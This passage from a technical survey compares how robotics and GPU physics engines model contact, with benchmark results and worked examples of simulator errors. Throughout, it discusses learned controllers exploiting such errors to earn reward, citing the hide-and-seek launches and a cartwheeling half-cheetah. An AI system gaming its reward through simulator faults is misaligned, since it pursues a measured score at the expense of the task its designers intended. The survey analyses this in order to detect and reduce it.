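MuJoCo's developers wrote it for robotics. Bullet, ODE, PhysX and Havok come from games and graphics, where motion often only has to look right. The five engines approximate contact in different ways, so a gait that exploits errors in one engine may fail in another.

The table also includes Drake, RaiSim and DART (another robotics engine), which appear in some of the tests below. Its last column combines the classification by Le Lidec and colleagues with the effects of softening a contact.

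| Engine | Coordinates | Contact model | Solver | Contact laws relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Reduced | Soft, convex; round cone or pyramid | Newton (default), PGS or conjugate gradient | Signorini; maximum dissipation when contacts creep; Coulomb with the pyramid |
| Bullet | Reduced by default, originally maximal | Linear complementarity with a pyramid | PGS (default) or a direct method | Coulomb, maximum dissipation |
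| ODE | Maximal | Linear complementarity with a pyramid | PGS or a direct method | Coulomb, maximum dissipation; Signorini where CFM softens a contact |
| PhysX | Reduced for articulations, maximal for separate bodies | Friction per contact patch; softness optional | PGS or TGS | Coulomb, maximum dissipation; Signorini where contacts are soft |
| Havok (2015) | Maximal, with a reduced option | Time stepping on velocities | – | – |
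| Drake | Reduced | Soft, convex; round cone | Newton | Signorini; maximum dissipation when contacts creep |
| RaiSim | Reduced | Hard; round cone | One contact at a time | Maximum dissipation |
| DART | Reduced | Linear complementarity with a pyramid | Direct method or PGS | Coulomb, maximum dissipation |

PhysX now handles friction differently from Bullet and ODE, although Le Lidec and colleagues group the three together. According to *Rigid Body Dynamics* in NVIDIA's PhysX documentation, the engine groups contact points into patches and applies friction at no more than two points in each, called anchors. It adds up the normal forces over the patch and gives each anchor an equal share, regardless of where the load is. Users could once choose two other friction methods instead, but NVIDIA's *Migrating From PhysX SDK 5.5 to 5.6* lists both as removed.

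Suppose the 50 kg robot stands on one foot with μ = 0.8 and 90% of its weight on the heel, and that the heel and toe are single points 20 cm apart. The toe can supply only 39 N of friction, so the foot can resist a twist of 7.8 N·m. With the load split equally between two anchors, the foot can resist 39 N·m, five times as much. A simulated robot could therefore lean back on its heel and still resist turning more strongly than a real one could.

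### The 2015 comparison

Erez and colleagues, who developed MuJoCo, ran identical models in all five engines. Nobody has a formula for the correct motion of a humanoid thrashing on the floor, so they compared each engine with itself. They first ran it with a timestep of 1/64 ms to get a reference motion. Then they restarted it from ten points along that motion with a longer timestep h, and averaged the distance between the bodies' new positions p and their reference positions p̄:

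$$D(h) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \operatorname{mean}_t \,\lVert p_k(t;h) - \bar p_k(t)\rVert .$$

Each restart covered only a short interval. Once two simulations have drifted apart, further separation may be physically correct, especially when the motion is nearly chaotic.

They used four test systems:

- an arm and hand with 35 degrees of freedom, holding a capsule
- a humanoid with 25 degrees of freedom that fell over and wriggled under preset joint torques
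- a chain of five links on frictionless hinges, with no contacts
- 27 loose capsules dropped on the floor

MuJoCo was orders of magnitude more self-consistent than the other engines, even on the capsules. PhysX and Havok were the least consistent. The speed ranking depended more on the system being simulated. For the humanoid, MuJoCo computed about 14,500 steps per second, compared with 9,100 for ODE and 3,800 for PhysX. For the loose capsules, ODE reached 23,700 steps per second and MuJoCo 3,600.

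For the energy test, Erez and colleagues switched off gravity, contacts, joint limits and motors, so the humanoid's energy should have stayed constant. MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator had the least energy drift by orders of magnitude, but it had no advantage in the tests with contacts. ODE conserved the humanoid's angular momentum very well, probably because it treats Coriolis forces semi-implicitly.

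Self-consistency does not measure realism. An engine with no friction could get a perfect score if it reproduced the same frictionless motion at every timestep size. MuJoCo's soft contacts may also have helped its score, because a contact that slows a body over 20 ms is easier to integrate with long timesteps than one that stops it instantly.

The grasp test was closer to a practical task. Roboticists had recently struggled with grasping in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, which used ODE, so Erez and colleagues looked for the longest timestep at which the hand still held the capsule while the arm swung. That timestep was 16 ms in MuJoCo, 2 ms in PhysX, 1/4 ms in ODE and 1/32 ms in Bullet. They tried only timesteps that differed by factors of two, so each figure is accurate to within a factor of two. They could not test Havok because they found no reliable way to read its joint angles.

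All four engines could hold the capsule at short enough timesteps, so none of their contact models made the grasp impossible. The fingers' servos may explain part of the difference in the timesteps they needed. Erez and colleagues used the built-in controllers in MuJoCo and PhysX, and MuJoCo's controller treats damping implicitly. In ODE and Bullet, they computed the servo torques themselves and applied them explicitly. With their stiffness of 0.4 N·m/rad and damping of 0.005 N·m·s/rad, a 10 g fingertip 3 cm long would then become unstable at timesteps above about 1.1 ms. That could have kept ODE and Bullet from matching MuJoCo's 16 ms even with perfect contacts, but it doesn't explain why Bullet needed 1/32 ms.

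### What PhysX has changed since

The 2015 version of PhysX is a poor guide to the current engine. Erez and colleagues simulated robots in it as separate bodies held together by joints, and found that PhysX's articulations did not use true joint coordinates. According to NVIDIA's *Articulations*, articulations now use these coordinates, so their joints can't separate. A closed loop still needs an ordinary joint, which can make the simulation unstable. PhysX 4.0 also added the TGS solver.

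In 2015, both PhysX and Havok ignored Coriolis forces. Erez and colleagues thought this made them unsuitable for robotics that needs accuracy. PhysX articulations now include these forces, according to a reply to lowellm in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Physics simulator options*. For separate bodies, a flag turns on gyroscopic forces, though NVIDIA says leaving them off improves speed and stability. A Havok engineer suggested how users could add the missing forces by hand, but that advice and the test results apply to Havok as it was in 2015.

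Leaving out the gyroscopic torque also removes the energy gain that explicit integration gives a tumbling body. A thrown book then keeps the same angular velocity, and so the same kinetic energy, until something touches it. But its angular momentum, which should keep a fixed direction, sweeps around a cone. In the earlier example, with moments of inertia in the ratio 1:2:3 and equal spin about each axis, that direction swings by up to 44° during each turn. A controller could not gain speed from this error, but it might learn a mid-air turn that no real body could make.

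### Comparison with measured impacts

The cube tosses that Acosta and colleagues used to fit friction also show how closely each engine can match real motion. Even with the best settings they could find, the average errors were substantial:

| Engine | Position error (share of cube's width) | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° |

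Shortening the timestep below 1/1480 s did not help, so most of the error probably came from the contact models rather than from integration.

MuJoCo's contacts lasted too long, and their forces were too low. The best-fitting stiffness and damping correspond to a spring frequency of 57 rad/s and a damping ratio of 0.39. With those values, a cube that lands flat at 1 m/s sinks about 1 cm, stays in contact for 44 ms and rebounds at 37% of its landing speed, a restitution of 0.37. The real cube's restitution was 0.125. Other settings improved individual tosses, but none of the others tested improved the average.

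The ranking reversed for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues replayed the measured motor torques from 22 jumps and compared the 50 ms around each landing. The weighted error was 30 for MuJoCo and 38 for Drake. But the MuJoCo model included the rods that form closed loops in Cassie's legs, while the Drake model approximated them, so the difference may not come from the contact models. Acosta and colleagues excluded Bullet because it didn't directly support the added inertia of Cassie's motors and gears. They also considered Isaac Gym, a GPU simulator built on PhysX, but it simulated the tosses poorly and did not yet let users change the contact softness.

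Acosta and colleagues conclude that the engines reproduce most of the motion well and that a wide range of contact settings works. This is encouraging for someone testing an ordinary controller, but for a learned one the worst cases matter more than the average. The standard deviation of the rotation error was about 20° in every engine, as large as the average, because some simulated cubes landed on the wrong face. The tosses that went wrong in all three engines often involved an edge or corner striking the table while sliding. A policy that exploits such errors would produce those impacts far more often than a person tossing cubes.

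### RaiSim's benchmark

SimBenchmark compares RaiSim, Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo and DART. Dongho Kang and Jemin Hwangbo, who develop RaiSim, ran the benchmark before that engine's release. Where possible, they compared motion with an exact solution instead of with each engine's own behaviour at a short timestep. The seven tests range from a single bouncing ball to the four-legged robot ANYmal.

RaiSim came first in four tests. Bullet was best at simulating objects that slide and roll. ODE was best at conserving ANYmal's momentum, though it took a lot of computing time, and MuJoCo with Runge-Kutta was best at conserving its energy. As in the 2015 comparison, the developers' own engine did well on the tasks they considered important. The choice of tests affects the ranking, even if the measurements are correct.

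The specific faults are more useful than the ranking:

- ODE and DART failed to reproduce slipping under certain conditions.
- Bullet's bodies drifted badly out of position unless a separate correction ran after the solver.
- MuJoCo's contacts crept, so legged robots needed an extra correction.

SimBenchmark also reports that users could not control how much MuJoCo's contacts bounced, which they now can.

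### One walking controller in four engines

A good controller can hide large differences between engines. In *LocoTest* (2011), Giovanni and Yin moved an existing walking controller from ODE to PhysX, Bullet and Vortex, an engine used in mechanical engineering. The controller calculates joint torques at every step and keeps balance by adjusting where the feet land. They tested nine walking styles, including a sneak and a drunken walk, with a timestep of 0.5 ms.

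All nine worked in every engine as soon as they had moved the controller. To compare the gaits, Giovanni and Yin averaged the distance between corresponding body parts over ten strides and divided it by the character's height. Vortex stayed within 3% of ODE for every style, and Bullet within 6%. PhysX differed by 2% to 15% for eight styles and by 83% for the sneak. Switching ODE from its direct solver to PGS changed the motion by less than 0.2%. (They identify the direct method as Dantzig's algorithm, while Le Lidec and colleagues list Lemke's.)

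They also increased the timestep until the normal walk failed:

| Engine | Longest stable timestep | Longest timestep without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| ODE | 18 ms | 1.6 ms |
| PhysX | 150 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Bullet | 100 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Vortex | 35 ms | 1.6 ms |

PhysX stayed stable at timesteps eight times longer than ODE could handle, but its walker was the first to fall, which shows that a stable simulation can still produce inaccurate motion.

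The controller also recovered in all four engines after a push of about 290 N lasting 0.2 s. Giovanni and Yin warn that their results are specific to this controller and each engine's default settings. The feedback that corrects a push also corrects small differences in physics, so the agreement shows that the engines are similar enough for ordinary walking, but not that a policy trained to exploit one engine would work in the others.

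### Accuracy and exploitability

A benchmark usually reports an average error, whereas training depends on the error of the controller it selects. Using T for true performance and e for the simulator's error, as before, the two quantities are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert e_i\rvert \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\max_i\,(T_i + e_i).$$

Suppose one engine damps all motion and underestimates the speed of each of 1,000 gaits by 0.2 m/s. Another gets 999 of them exactly right but simulates a useless shuffle at 3 m/s when it really moves at 0.2 m/s. The second engine's average error is 0.0028 m/s, about 70 times smaller. But if the best real gait runs at 2 m/s, training finds that gait in the first engine but the shuffle in the second.

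Heavy damping can be harmful. It rarely slows every gait equally, so it can change which one looks best, and it can make balancing easier. Without damping, the tilt of a 1 m inverted pendulum grows about 23-fold in a second. With enough damping to halve a freely moving body's speed every 0.7 s, it grows only about 14-fold. A robot trained with this damping has more time to catch itself and may fall without it, even though the engine never added energy.

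In *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, Chung and Pollard (2016) rolled a 1 m cube down slopes of 0° to 30° in Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE, tuning each engine to match the exact solution. The cube should keep a quarter of its angular velocity when it lands on its next edge. On the 21° slope it should have rolled once, but in ODE it rolled twice, which by their equations means it kept at least a third. In Bullet, the cube lost most of its angular velocity at the first impact on a 26° slope. A policy rewarded for distance would learn to exploit the ODE error and avoid the Bullet one, although both make the simulation less accurate.

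An error also has to be repeatable for a policy to rely on it. In a second test, Chung and Pollard pushed the cube across a flat floor with different forces and directions and recorded which face ended up on top. Similar pushes should usually have similar results. ODE and DART were the most predictable, although neither had matched the exact solution especially well in the first test. MuJoCo had done best in that test, but the lightly damped contacts that helped it there made the cube bounce unpredictably in the second. Raising the damping made MuJoCo's results look much more regular, but they then matched the exact solution less well.

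Chung and Pollard value predictability because it helps a learning algorithm improve a controller, but it probably also helps the algorithm exploit simulator errors. If small differences in how a foot lands sometimes add energy and sometimes remove it, the gains partly cancel over many episodes. When an error always benefits the same movement, training can reinforce that movement.

The number of known exploits doesn't show which engine is most vulnerable. MuJoCo was the most self-consistent engine in 2015, yet the hide-and-seek launches and the cartwheeling half-cheetah both happened in it. Learning researchers have used MuJoCo heavily, so exploits have had more chances to appear there than in less-used engines. A fair comparison would have to account for how many training runs each engine was used for and how many exploits went unnoticed or unreported.

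None of the comparisons described here trains a policy on the same task in several engines and counts the exploits. Erez and colleagues used fixed torques and simple servos, Acosta and colleagues replayed recorded motion, and Giovanni and Yin moved a controller that already worked. Their results help identify errors that a policy might exploit, but they do not rank the engines by exploitability.

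A direct test would train the same robot in each engine with the same reward and number of steps, using several random seeds. Researchers would then correct the suspected error in each engine and count the policies whose reward collapsed. They would also have to match the contact settings as closely as the engines allow. Otherwise, a soft floor in one engine and a hard floor in another could affect the count more than the engines themselves.

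## Speed against accuracy in GPU simulators

Many learned controllers now train on graphics processors (GPUs), which simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once. The best-known speedup is for a robot hand learning to turn a cube to a target orientation. OpenAI's training run took 30 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs. In Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator, the same task took under an hour on one A100 GPU, according to Abuelsamen. The two runs also used different physics engines, since OpenAI used MuJoCo and Isaac Gym uses PhysX.

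Faster simulation also exposes errors sooner in training. One GPU version of MuJoCo simulates a humanoid at 3.35 million steps per second, according to MuJoCo's documentation. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a billion steps occurs about every five minutes.

### What thousands of copies demand

A GPU is fastest when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once, so each copy of the robot should need about the same amount of work. But the number of iterations needed to solve contacts can vary between copies. If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of needing more than ten solver iterations in a given step, the chance that at least one of 8,192 copies will need more than ten is 1 − 0.999⁸¹⁹², or 99.97%. If the solver waits for every copy to converge, the whole batch will therefore take more than ten iterations on almost every step, even though most copies need ten or fewer.

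Designers can avoid waiting for slow solves by capping the number of solver iterations. The cap doesn't affect steps that converge quickly, but it stops the solver before it converges in difficult postures, which a policy could learn to seek out.

GPU programs also tend to reserve memory in advance, which requires guessing the maximum number of contacts. In MuJoCo Warp, the user sets an expected number per copy of the simulation, and all the copies share the total. With 8,192 robots and 20 contacts each, there is room for 163,840. If every robot falls over early in training and lies on 24 contact points, the batch needs 196,608, and a sixth of the contacts don't fit. According to MuJoCo's documentation, an overflow leads to undefined behaviour. The engine records overflows and prints warnings by default, but printing can slow training severely, which gives users a reason to switch it off.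 Because the space is shared, contacts from other robots could fill it and leave one robot without support.

Most GPU engines store numbers in 32 bits, whereas MuJoCo on a CPU uses 64 by default. A 32-bit number near 300 can change only in increments of about 0.00003, so the torso of a robot 300 m from the origin can't move by less than about 0.03 mm per timestep. With a 2 ms timestep, a torso with a computed speed of 7 mm/s stays where it is because each movement rounds to zero. At 8 mm/s, each movement rounds up to 0.03 mm, so the torso moves at about 15 mm/s. Halving the timestep makes this worse because each movement is then half as large. A robot can get that far out by running, or because the engine lays out copies of the scene on one large grid.

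Simple collision shapes save time but can add support that the real object lacks. MuJoCo's guide to MJX, another GPU version of the engine, recommends fewer than about 32 vertices for a mesh that collides with other meshes. A drinks can made from 32 vertices has 16 flat sides. It can rest on an 11° slope where a round can would roll, and a robot hand could steady it more easily than a real can.

Lengthening the timestep is the most direct way to save computation, but it increases most of the errors described in earlier sections. *Isaac Gym* reports its timesteps, which few engine papers do.

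### Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab

*Isaac Gym* (2021) describes a system that keeps the physics, observations and rewards on the GPU, so no data moves to the CPU and back during training. With 4,096 copies running on one A100, a simulated four-legged "ant" took 20 seconds to learn to run, and a humanoid took less than four minutes.

The timestep was 5 ms for the four-legged robot ANYmal, 8.3 ms for the humanoid and the robot hand, and 16.7 ms for an arm that stacks cubes, compared with MuJoCo's default of 2 ms. At 8.3 ms, a fingertip closing at 1 m/s moves 8.3 mm between collision checks, far enough to pass the middle of a thin object and flip the contact normal. The substeps in PhysX's Temporal Gauss-Seidel solver don't help with a contact that collision detection has missed.

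Isaac Gym has settings that limit how fast bodies can move, how strongly contacts can push and how much overlap the solver corrects at once. These limits should prevent the worst ejections, in which overlapping bodies are thrown apart. They can also hide a problem, because the overlap may instead last for many steps and give a hand something to push against.

NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes the successor to Isaac Gym. According to Abuelsamen, the successor runs on a newer version of PhysX that can use signed distance fields for hollow objects. The two simulators can therefore give different results for whether a finger fits through a mug's handle, although both use PhysX.

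### Brax and MJX

Brax began with the spring joints described earlier. Its second version let users choose between several physics pipelines. The spring pipeline kept the cheap approach, and the generalised pipeline used reduced coordinates. The positional pipeline moved bodies until they satisfied their joints and contacts, then calculated their velocities from how far they had moved:

$$v^{+} = \frac{q^{+} - q}{h} .$$

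This method is very stable, but correcting an overlap also counts as movement. Removing 1 mm of overlap in a 2 ms step gives the body an extra 0.5 m/s unless the engine subtracts it afterwards. A gait could therefore work in one Brax pipeline and fail in another.

MJX has replaced the generalised pipeline, which is no longer maintained, according to MuJoCo. The original version of MJX reimplements MuJoCo in JAX, a Google library for computing on GPUs and similar chips. JAX requires array sizes to be fixed in advance, so the time spent on contacts depends on how many could occur, not how many do. A humanoid with 20 collision shapes has 210 possible contact pairs, 190 between its own parts and 20 with the floor. MJX has to allow for all of them even when the humanoid is standing still and only its two feet touch anything.

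Users shorten this list by naming the pairs that may collide, or by capping the number of pairs and contact points. MuJoCo's guide gives the example of a humanoid task that restarts when the robot begins to fall, so not every body part needs to collide with the floor. This is sensible as long as the restart works, but if a policy can get a knee below the floor without triggering the restart, nothing will push the knee back up. If a cap allows just enough contact points for normal walking, putting a hand on the ground could remove a contact somewhere else.

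The guide also recommends reducing the solver's iterations until the simulation is only just stable. Its reason is that "accurate solver forces are not so important in reinforcement learning", because designers often add noise to the physics anyway. But noise in the mass or friction doesn't cancel a solver error that always has the same sign. The advice is safer for MuJoCo's Newton solver, which often needs only one iteration, than for projected Gauss-Seidel.

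The guide also suggests switching off the implicit treatment of joint damping in the Euler integrator, which it says is often unnecessary for stability. The limit on explicit damping then applies again. At a timestep of 2 ms, a finger link with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² would speed up instead of slowing down if its damping exceeded 0.1 N·m·s/rad.

A gripper test in *GS-Playground* shows how much the integrator can matter. A simulated Franka gripper had to hold a cube under the same model, timestep and commands in each run. With MuJoCo's Euler integrator, the contact forces oscillated strongly, and the gripper dropped the cube almost immediately, even at grip levels that should in theory have held it. MuJoCo's implicitfast integrator removed most of the oscillation. GS-Playground, a competing simulator, held the cube most steadily, but the difference between MuJoCo's two integrators doesn't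 depend on that comparison.

In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) used MJX to train a policy for turning a cube with a LEAP robot hand, then tested it on the real hand. Training took about 35 minutes on one RTX 4090 GPU. In ten trials, the hand completed a median of 3.5 rotations before it failed, and 27 in its best trial. It failed most often because the cube got wedged between the fingers and the palm. Zakka and colleagues suggest that better camera coverage and more accurate collision shapes could help, but they didn't test how much of the problem came from the simulated shapes.

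### MuJoCo Warp and Newton

MuJoCo Warp, which NVIDIA and Google DeepMind develop together, handles contacts and detailed meshes much better than the JAX version of MuJoCo. Its solver can stop as soon as every parallel simulation has converged, so users gain less speed by cutting iterations.

It supports most of MuJoCo's features, and the remaining gaps are closing. The MuJoCo 3.7.0 documentation listed the ellipsoid fluid model as missing, but the current feature table includes it. Two contact features are still missing, the PGS solver and the noslip pass. The lack of PGS matters little, but without noslip, users have to rely on the elliptic friction cone and a higher impratio to reduce the creep of held objects.

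Several smaller differences also affect contact:

- MuJoCo Warp always starts each solve from the previous answer, without ordinary MuJoCo's check against zero contact force. A landing is therefore more likely to push the robot back up if a low iteration limit stops the solver early.
- Two boxes touch at no more than four points by default, although an optional routine allows eight and may make stacks more stable.
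- Two runs of the same program on a GPU can give slightly different results, because the order of some additions varies. An engineer who replays a suspicious movement may not see it again. Running the simulation on a CPU avoids this.

Newton, another GPU simulator, can use MuJoCo Warp to move its robots, but the conversion loses some properties. According to Newton's documentation, the conversion ignores limits on joint speed. A motor that can't exceed 20 rad/s on the real robot could turn faster in simulation whenever its torque allowed, and training a policy to throw or run would tend to reward the extra speed. Hollow meshes also become solid unless the user switches to Newton's own collision detection.

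Newton's collision filters, which keep overlapping parts such as a thigh and a shin from colliding, can fail without a warning. The conversion supports up to 32 groups of shapes. If a model needs more, the shapes in the extra groups collide with everything, so contact forces could push on a joint that the designer thought was protected.

For pairs that use the general collision routine, Newton allows only one contact point by default. If a cube resting on a flat table touches it at only one corner, the table needs to push with just a quarter of the cube's weight to stop that corner from falling, because the push also rotates the cube. The rest of the cube drops slightly, another corner touches in a later step, and the cube rocks. An option raises the limit to four points.

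### Genesis

Genesis combines a rigid-body engine with solvers for cloth, liquids and soft materials. Its rigid contacts closely resemble MuJoCo's. They are soft in the same way and can be solved with either Newton's method or conjugate gradient. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* explains that each contact uses a four-sided friction pyramid, which makes friction vary slightly with direction.

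The friction pyramid has the same shape as MuJoCo's, which loses 29% of the grip along the diagonal, so the error is more than slight. Because the error reduces grip, a policy is more likely to learn to turn its feet towards an axis with more grip than to gain traction that no real floor could provide.

### Why frame rates can't be compared

Developers often advertise a simulator's speed in frames or steps per second. Abuelsamen shows that four well-known figures each measure something different. Two of them come from Orbit (the predecessor of Isaac Lab) and ManiSkill3 (a simulator for robots that learn from camera images).

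| Simulator | Steps or frames per second | What the figure includes | Hardware and number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 150,000 | Physics, observations and rewards for a robot hand | One A100, 16,384 copies |
| Isaac Lab | Over 900,000 | A full training loop, including learning | Eight RTX Pro 6000s, 16,384 copies |
| ManiSkill3 | Up to 30,000 | Physics and camera images, with random actions and no rewards | One RTX 4090, number not given |
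| Orbit | 125,000 | Physics only | One RTX 3090, number not given |

A "step" can vary in length. In the Isaac Gym test, the hand received a new command every 1/60 s, so 150,000 steps covered 2,500 seconds of simulated time. Another version of the same task gives a command every 1/20 s, so the same number of steps would cover 7,500 seconds and require three times as much physics computation.

Simulation speed depends as much on the number of contacts as on the hardware. For a single humanoid, MuJoCo's developers measured 950,000 steps per second with the JAX version of MJX on an A100 GPU, and 1.8 million with ordinary MuJoCo on a 64-core CPU. As they added humanoids to the scene, which adds contacts, the GPU version slowed more sharply than the CPU version. A GPU simulator therefore isn't always faster, even when it runs 8,192 copies of the scene.

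Frame rates may also exaggerate the benefit of simpler physics. In a breakdown of training time by Zakka and colleagues, cited by Abuelsamen, physics took only a few percent and updating the policy took most of the rest. If physics takes 5% of the time, tripling that with more solver iterations or a shorter timestep lengthens training by only 10%. Simpler physics saves more time when a robot has many contacts and a small neural network.

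### What engine papers leave out

Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey covers 15 simulators and the 113 learning methods mentioned earlier. Only two of the papers describing the simulators report how far bodies sink into each other, and both are about contact accuracy. None of the simulator papers gives a default timestep, although three give the timestep for a particular experiment. Of 47 research papers that name a GPU simulator, 19 don't report how many copies of the simulation they ran.

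The word "penetration" doesn't appear in the *Isaac Gym* paper, but the assembly tasks in NVIDIA's own collection of training tasks measure penetration and reduce the reward as the depth approaches a millimetre. This suggests that the designers expected policies to earn reward by pushing parts into each other. It is the survey's closest evidence of exploitation in a GPU engine, though it doesn't describe a policy that did this. The best-documented exploits, such as those in hide-and-seek, come from CPU simulators.

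Readers also can no longer tell from a simulator's name which physics it used. Newton offers several contact solvers, and MuJoCo's developers say Isaac Lab can run MuJoCo Warp through Newton. A policy "trained in Isaac Lab" may have learned with PhysX, where a foot can resist twisting too strongly, or with MuJoCo's soft contacts, where it can slide slowly. Someone who suspects an exploit would look for different errors in each case. Abuelsamen recommends that papers name the physics backend and solver as well as the framework.

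### Contact without a solver

Some researchers have removed the iterative solver altogether. Borse, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ComFree-Sim*, calculate each contact force directly from the velocity that the robot would have without contact. For each side of the friction pyramid, they use

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; -K\,(d + h\,u) - B\,u\bigr), \qquad u = v_n - \mu\,v_s ,$$

where K and B act as stiffness and damping, d is the signed distance, and v_s is the sliding speed in the direction of that side. Every contact is independent of the others, so the GPU can compute them all at once.

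Stiffness is hard to choose when the simulator computes each contact independently. If one contact alone would remove 80% of a body's approach speed, two at the same place would remove 160%, and the body would bounce back at 60% of its approach speed. The stiffness has to be low enough for the collision with the most contacts, which leaves contacts soft everywhere else.

Friction has a related weakness. While two opposite sides of the pyramid are both active, the difference between their forces gives a friction force of

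$$f_t = -2\mu^2\,(K h + B)\,v_s .$$

This is the formula for a damper. The force disappears when the sliding stops, so a loaded contact has to keep slipping.

Borse and colleagues compared their engine, ComFree-Sim, with MuJoCo Warp by dropping stacks of objects about 5 cm across. Both engines used the same collision detection and time integration. Average penetration was 1.7 mm in MuJoCo Warp, and in ComFree-Sim it ranged from 3.9 mm with the softest settings to 0.9 mm with the stiffest. In a separate speed test with many contacts, ComFree-Sim was about three times as fast as MuJoCo Warp, but it used the softest settings. Stiffer settings might be equally fast, because its contact formula takes the same time with any settings, but the paper doesn't report speed and accuracy for the same run.

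Their friction tests are less demanding. They show that a sliding cube slows smoothly and that higher friction coefficients stop a spinning ball or rolling cylinder sooner. They don't check whether the cube slows at μg, the rate Coulomb's law requires.

ComFree-Sim did well when used for planning on a real LEAP hand. The controller repeatedly simulated 256 sequences of movements and chose from the results. Across eight tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate was 51% with ComFree-Sim and 24% with MuJoCo Warp, mainly because faster simulation let the controller correct its plan more often. This is good evidence that speed can matter more than accuracy in planning, but weaker evidence about training, where a policy has billions of steps to find the contacts that the formula gets wrong.

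### Simpler contact in exchange for more samples

Many training methods already vary friction, add random forces or simplify shapes, then choose actions that work well on average. In *LODOS*, the simulator for detailed meshes described earlier, Beker and colleagues argue that the accuracy of each simulated copy then matters less, and that designers could accept simpler contact physics in return for many more copies.

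Whether this works depends on what kind of error the simpler physics adds. Suppose controller i runs in K copies. Its average score is

$$\bar S_i = T_i + e_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varepsilon_{ik} ,$$

where eᵢ is the error that all the copies share and εᵢₖ is the part that varies between them. Ten times as many copies make the varying part about three times smaller. The shared error stays the same. If every copy of a gripper lets objects creep downwards, averaging over a million grippers won't hold the object still.

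Beker and colleagues first tried ComFree-Sim's force formula with their own collision detection. Two simulated fingers squeezed a 10 kg cube hard enough for 120 N of friction, but the formula produced at most 8 N and the cube stayed on the ground. After they added a calculation that rescales the friction forces, the fingers lifted the cube. It slipped about 6 mm in the first tenth of a second, then almost stopped, creeping at 0.0014 mm/s while the fingers held it up. The original formula also couldn't hold up an arch of 25 stones, but the arch stood with two rounds of corrections. In MuJoCo Warp, the stones visibly slipped because the contact points jumped around between steps.

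The corrections reduce *LODOS*'s speed advantage over MuJoCo Warp. For 20 detailed figures falling onto a plane, *LODOS* was 22 times as fast without corrections, 15 times with one round and 10 times with the two rounds that the arch needed, with each simulator at its best batch size on an RTX 4080. MuJoCo Warp remains faster for simple shapes such as boxes and capsules. Beker and colleagues recommend ordinary MuJoCo for batches of fewer than about 256 copies and MuJoCo Warp for about 256 to 1,024. In their tests with detailed meshes, however, *LODOS* was faster than MuJoCo Warp at every batch size they timed on both simulators.

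The experiments don't test the main argument. Beker and colleagues used only 64 simulated futures at a time to control a robot hand, and they didn't vary the physics. They trained their walking policies in MuJoCo Warp and then ran them successfully in *LODOS*, which shows that the new engine can reproduce an ordinary gait. A better test of exploitation would be to train policies in *LODOS* with thousands of copies and then run them in an engine with stricter contacts.

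## Wrong and misleading gradients at contact in differentiable simulators

A differentiable simulator gets more information from each simulated run than an ordinary simulator, because it computes the gradient of the reward as well as the reward itself. The gradient is how much the reward would rise or fall if each of the controller's parameters changed slightly, so an optimiser can use it to adjust all the parameters at once in the direction that raises the reward. This works well for smooth motion, but contact often makes the gradient zero, far too large or wrong in sign.

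### Gradients by chain rule and by trial

Let θ stand for the controller's parameters, x_t for the robot's state at step t, r_t for the reward at that step and S for the total reward. The simulator applies the chain rule from step to step:

$$\frac{dx_{t+1}}{d\theta} = A_t\,\frac{dx_t}{d\theta} + B_t , \qquad \frac{dS}{d\theta} = \sum_t \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial x_t}\,\frac{dx_t}{d\theta} .$$

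The matrix A_t describes how the next state depends on the current state, including through the controller's reaction. B_t describes the parameters' direct effect on the next state. Most differentiable simulators compute the gradient backwards from the last step, because the computing time then hardly depends on the number of parameters.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs no derivatives of the physics. It adds random noise, sees which noise improved the reward, and moves that way. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compare the two approaches as estimates of the same quantity, the slope of the average reward under noise. In the simplest case, with noise w of standard deviation σ and N runs, they are

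$$g_{\text{trial}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[S(\theta+w_i)-S(\theta)\bigr]\,w_i , \qquad g_{\text{chain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(\theta+w_i) .$$

A trial gives one number, while a backward pass gives a derivative for every parameter, perhaps 10,000 of them. On smooth problems, the gradient from a backward pass is therefore usually much less noisy than one estimated from trial results.

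Two simulators with the same physics can return different gradients. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that one engine may differentiate the solver iterations it actually ran, while another differentiates the equation those iterations were meant to solve. The gradients agree only if both the solution and its derivatives have converged, so a solver that stops early can make the gradient inaccurate as well as the motion.

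### A bounce with the wrong sign

Take a ball that moves towards the floor at a constant speed v = 1 m/s, without gravity, and bounces back at the same speed. If it starts at height y₀, its height after a time T is

$$y_T = vT - y_0 .$$

The slope is −1. Raising the start by 1 cm delays the bounce by 10 ms, which leaves the ball 10 ms less to climb, so it ends 1 cm lower.

Now simulate it in N fixed steps of h = 1 ms, reversing the velocity at the first step that finds the ball below the floor. After n steps down and N − n steps up, the height is

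$$y_N = y_0 - n\,h v + (N-n)\,h v .$$

Differentiating this gives +1, because n is a whole number and almost never changes when y₀ changes by a tiny amount. But n increases by one each time the start rises by hv (1 mm), and each extra step down lowers the final height by 2 mm. Raising the start by 1 cm therefore adds 10 mm through the formula's first term and subtracts 20 mm through ten extra steps, so the ball ends 10 mm lower, which is correct. The graph of final height against starting height is a sawtooth that falls overall, although every tooth slopes upwards.

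*DiffTaichi* (Hu, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the programming language of the same name for differentiable simulators, described this fault in a simulator that otherwise worked well. Shortening the timestep doesn't help, because it makes the teeth smaller but leaves their slope at +1.

Their repair calculates the time of impact within the step. If the ball is at height y and will hit the floor after t_c = y/v, the engine uses the old velocity up to that moment and the new one afterwards:

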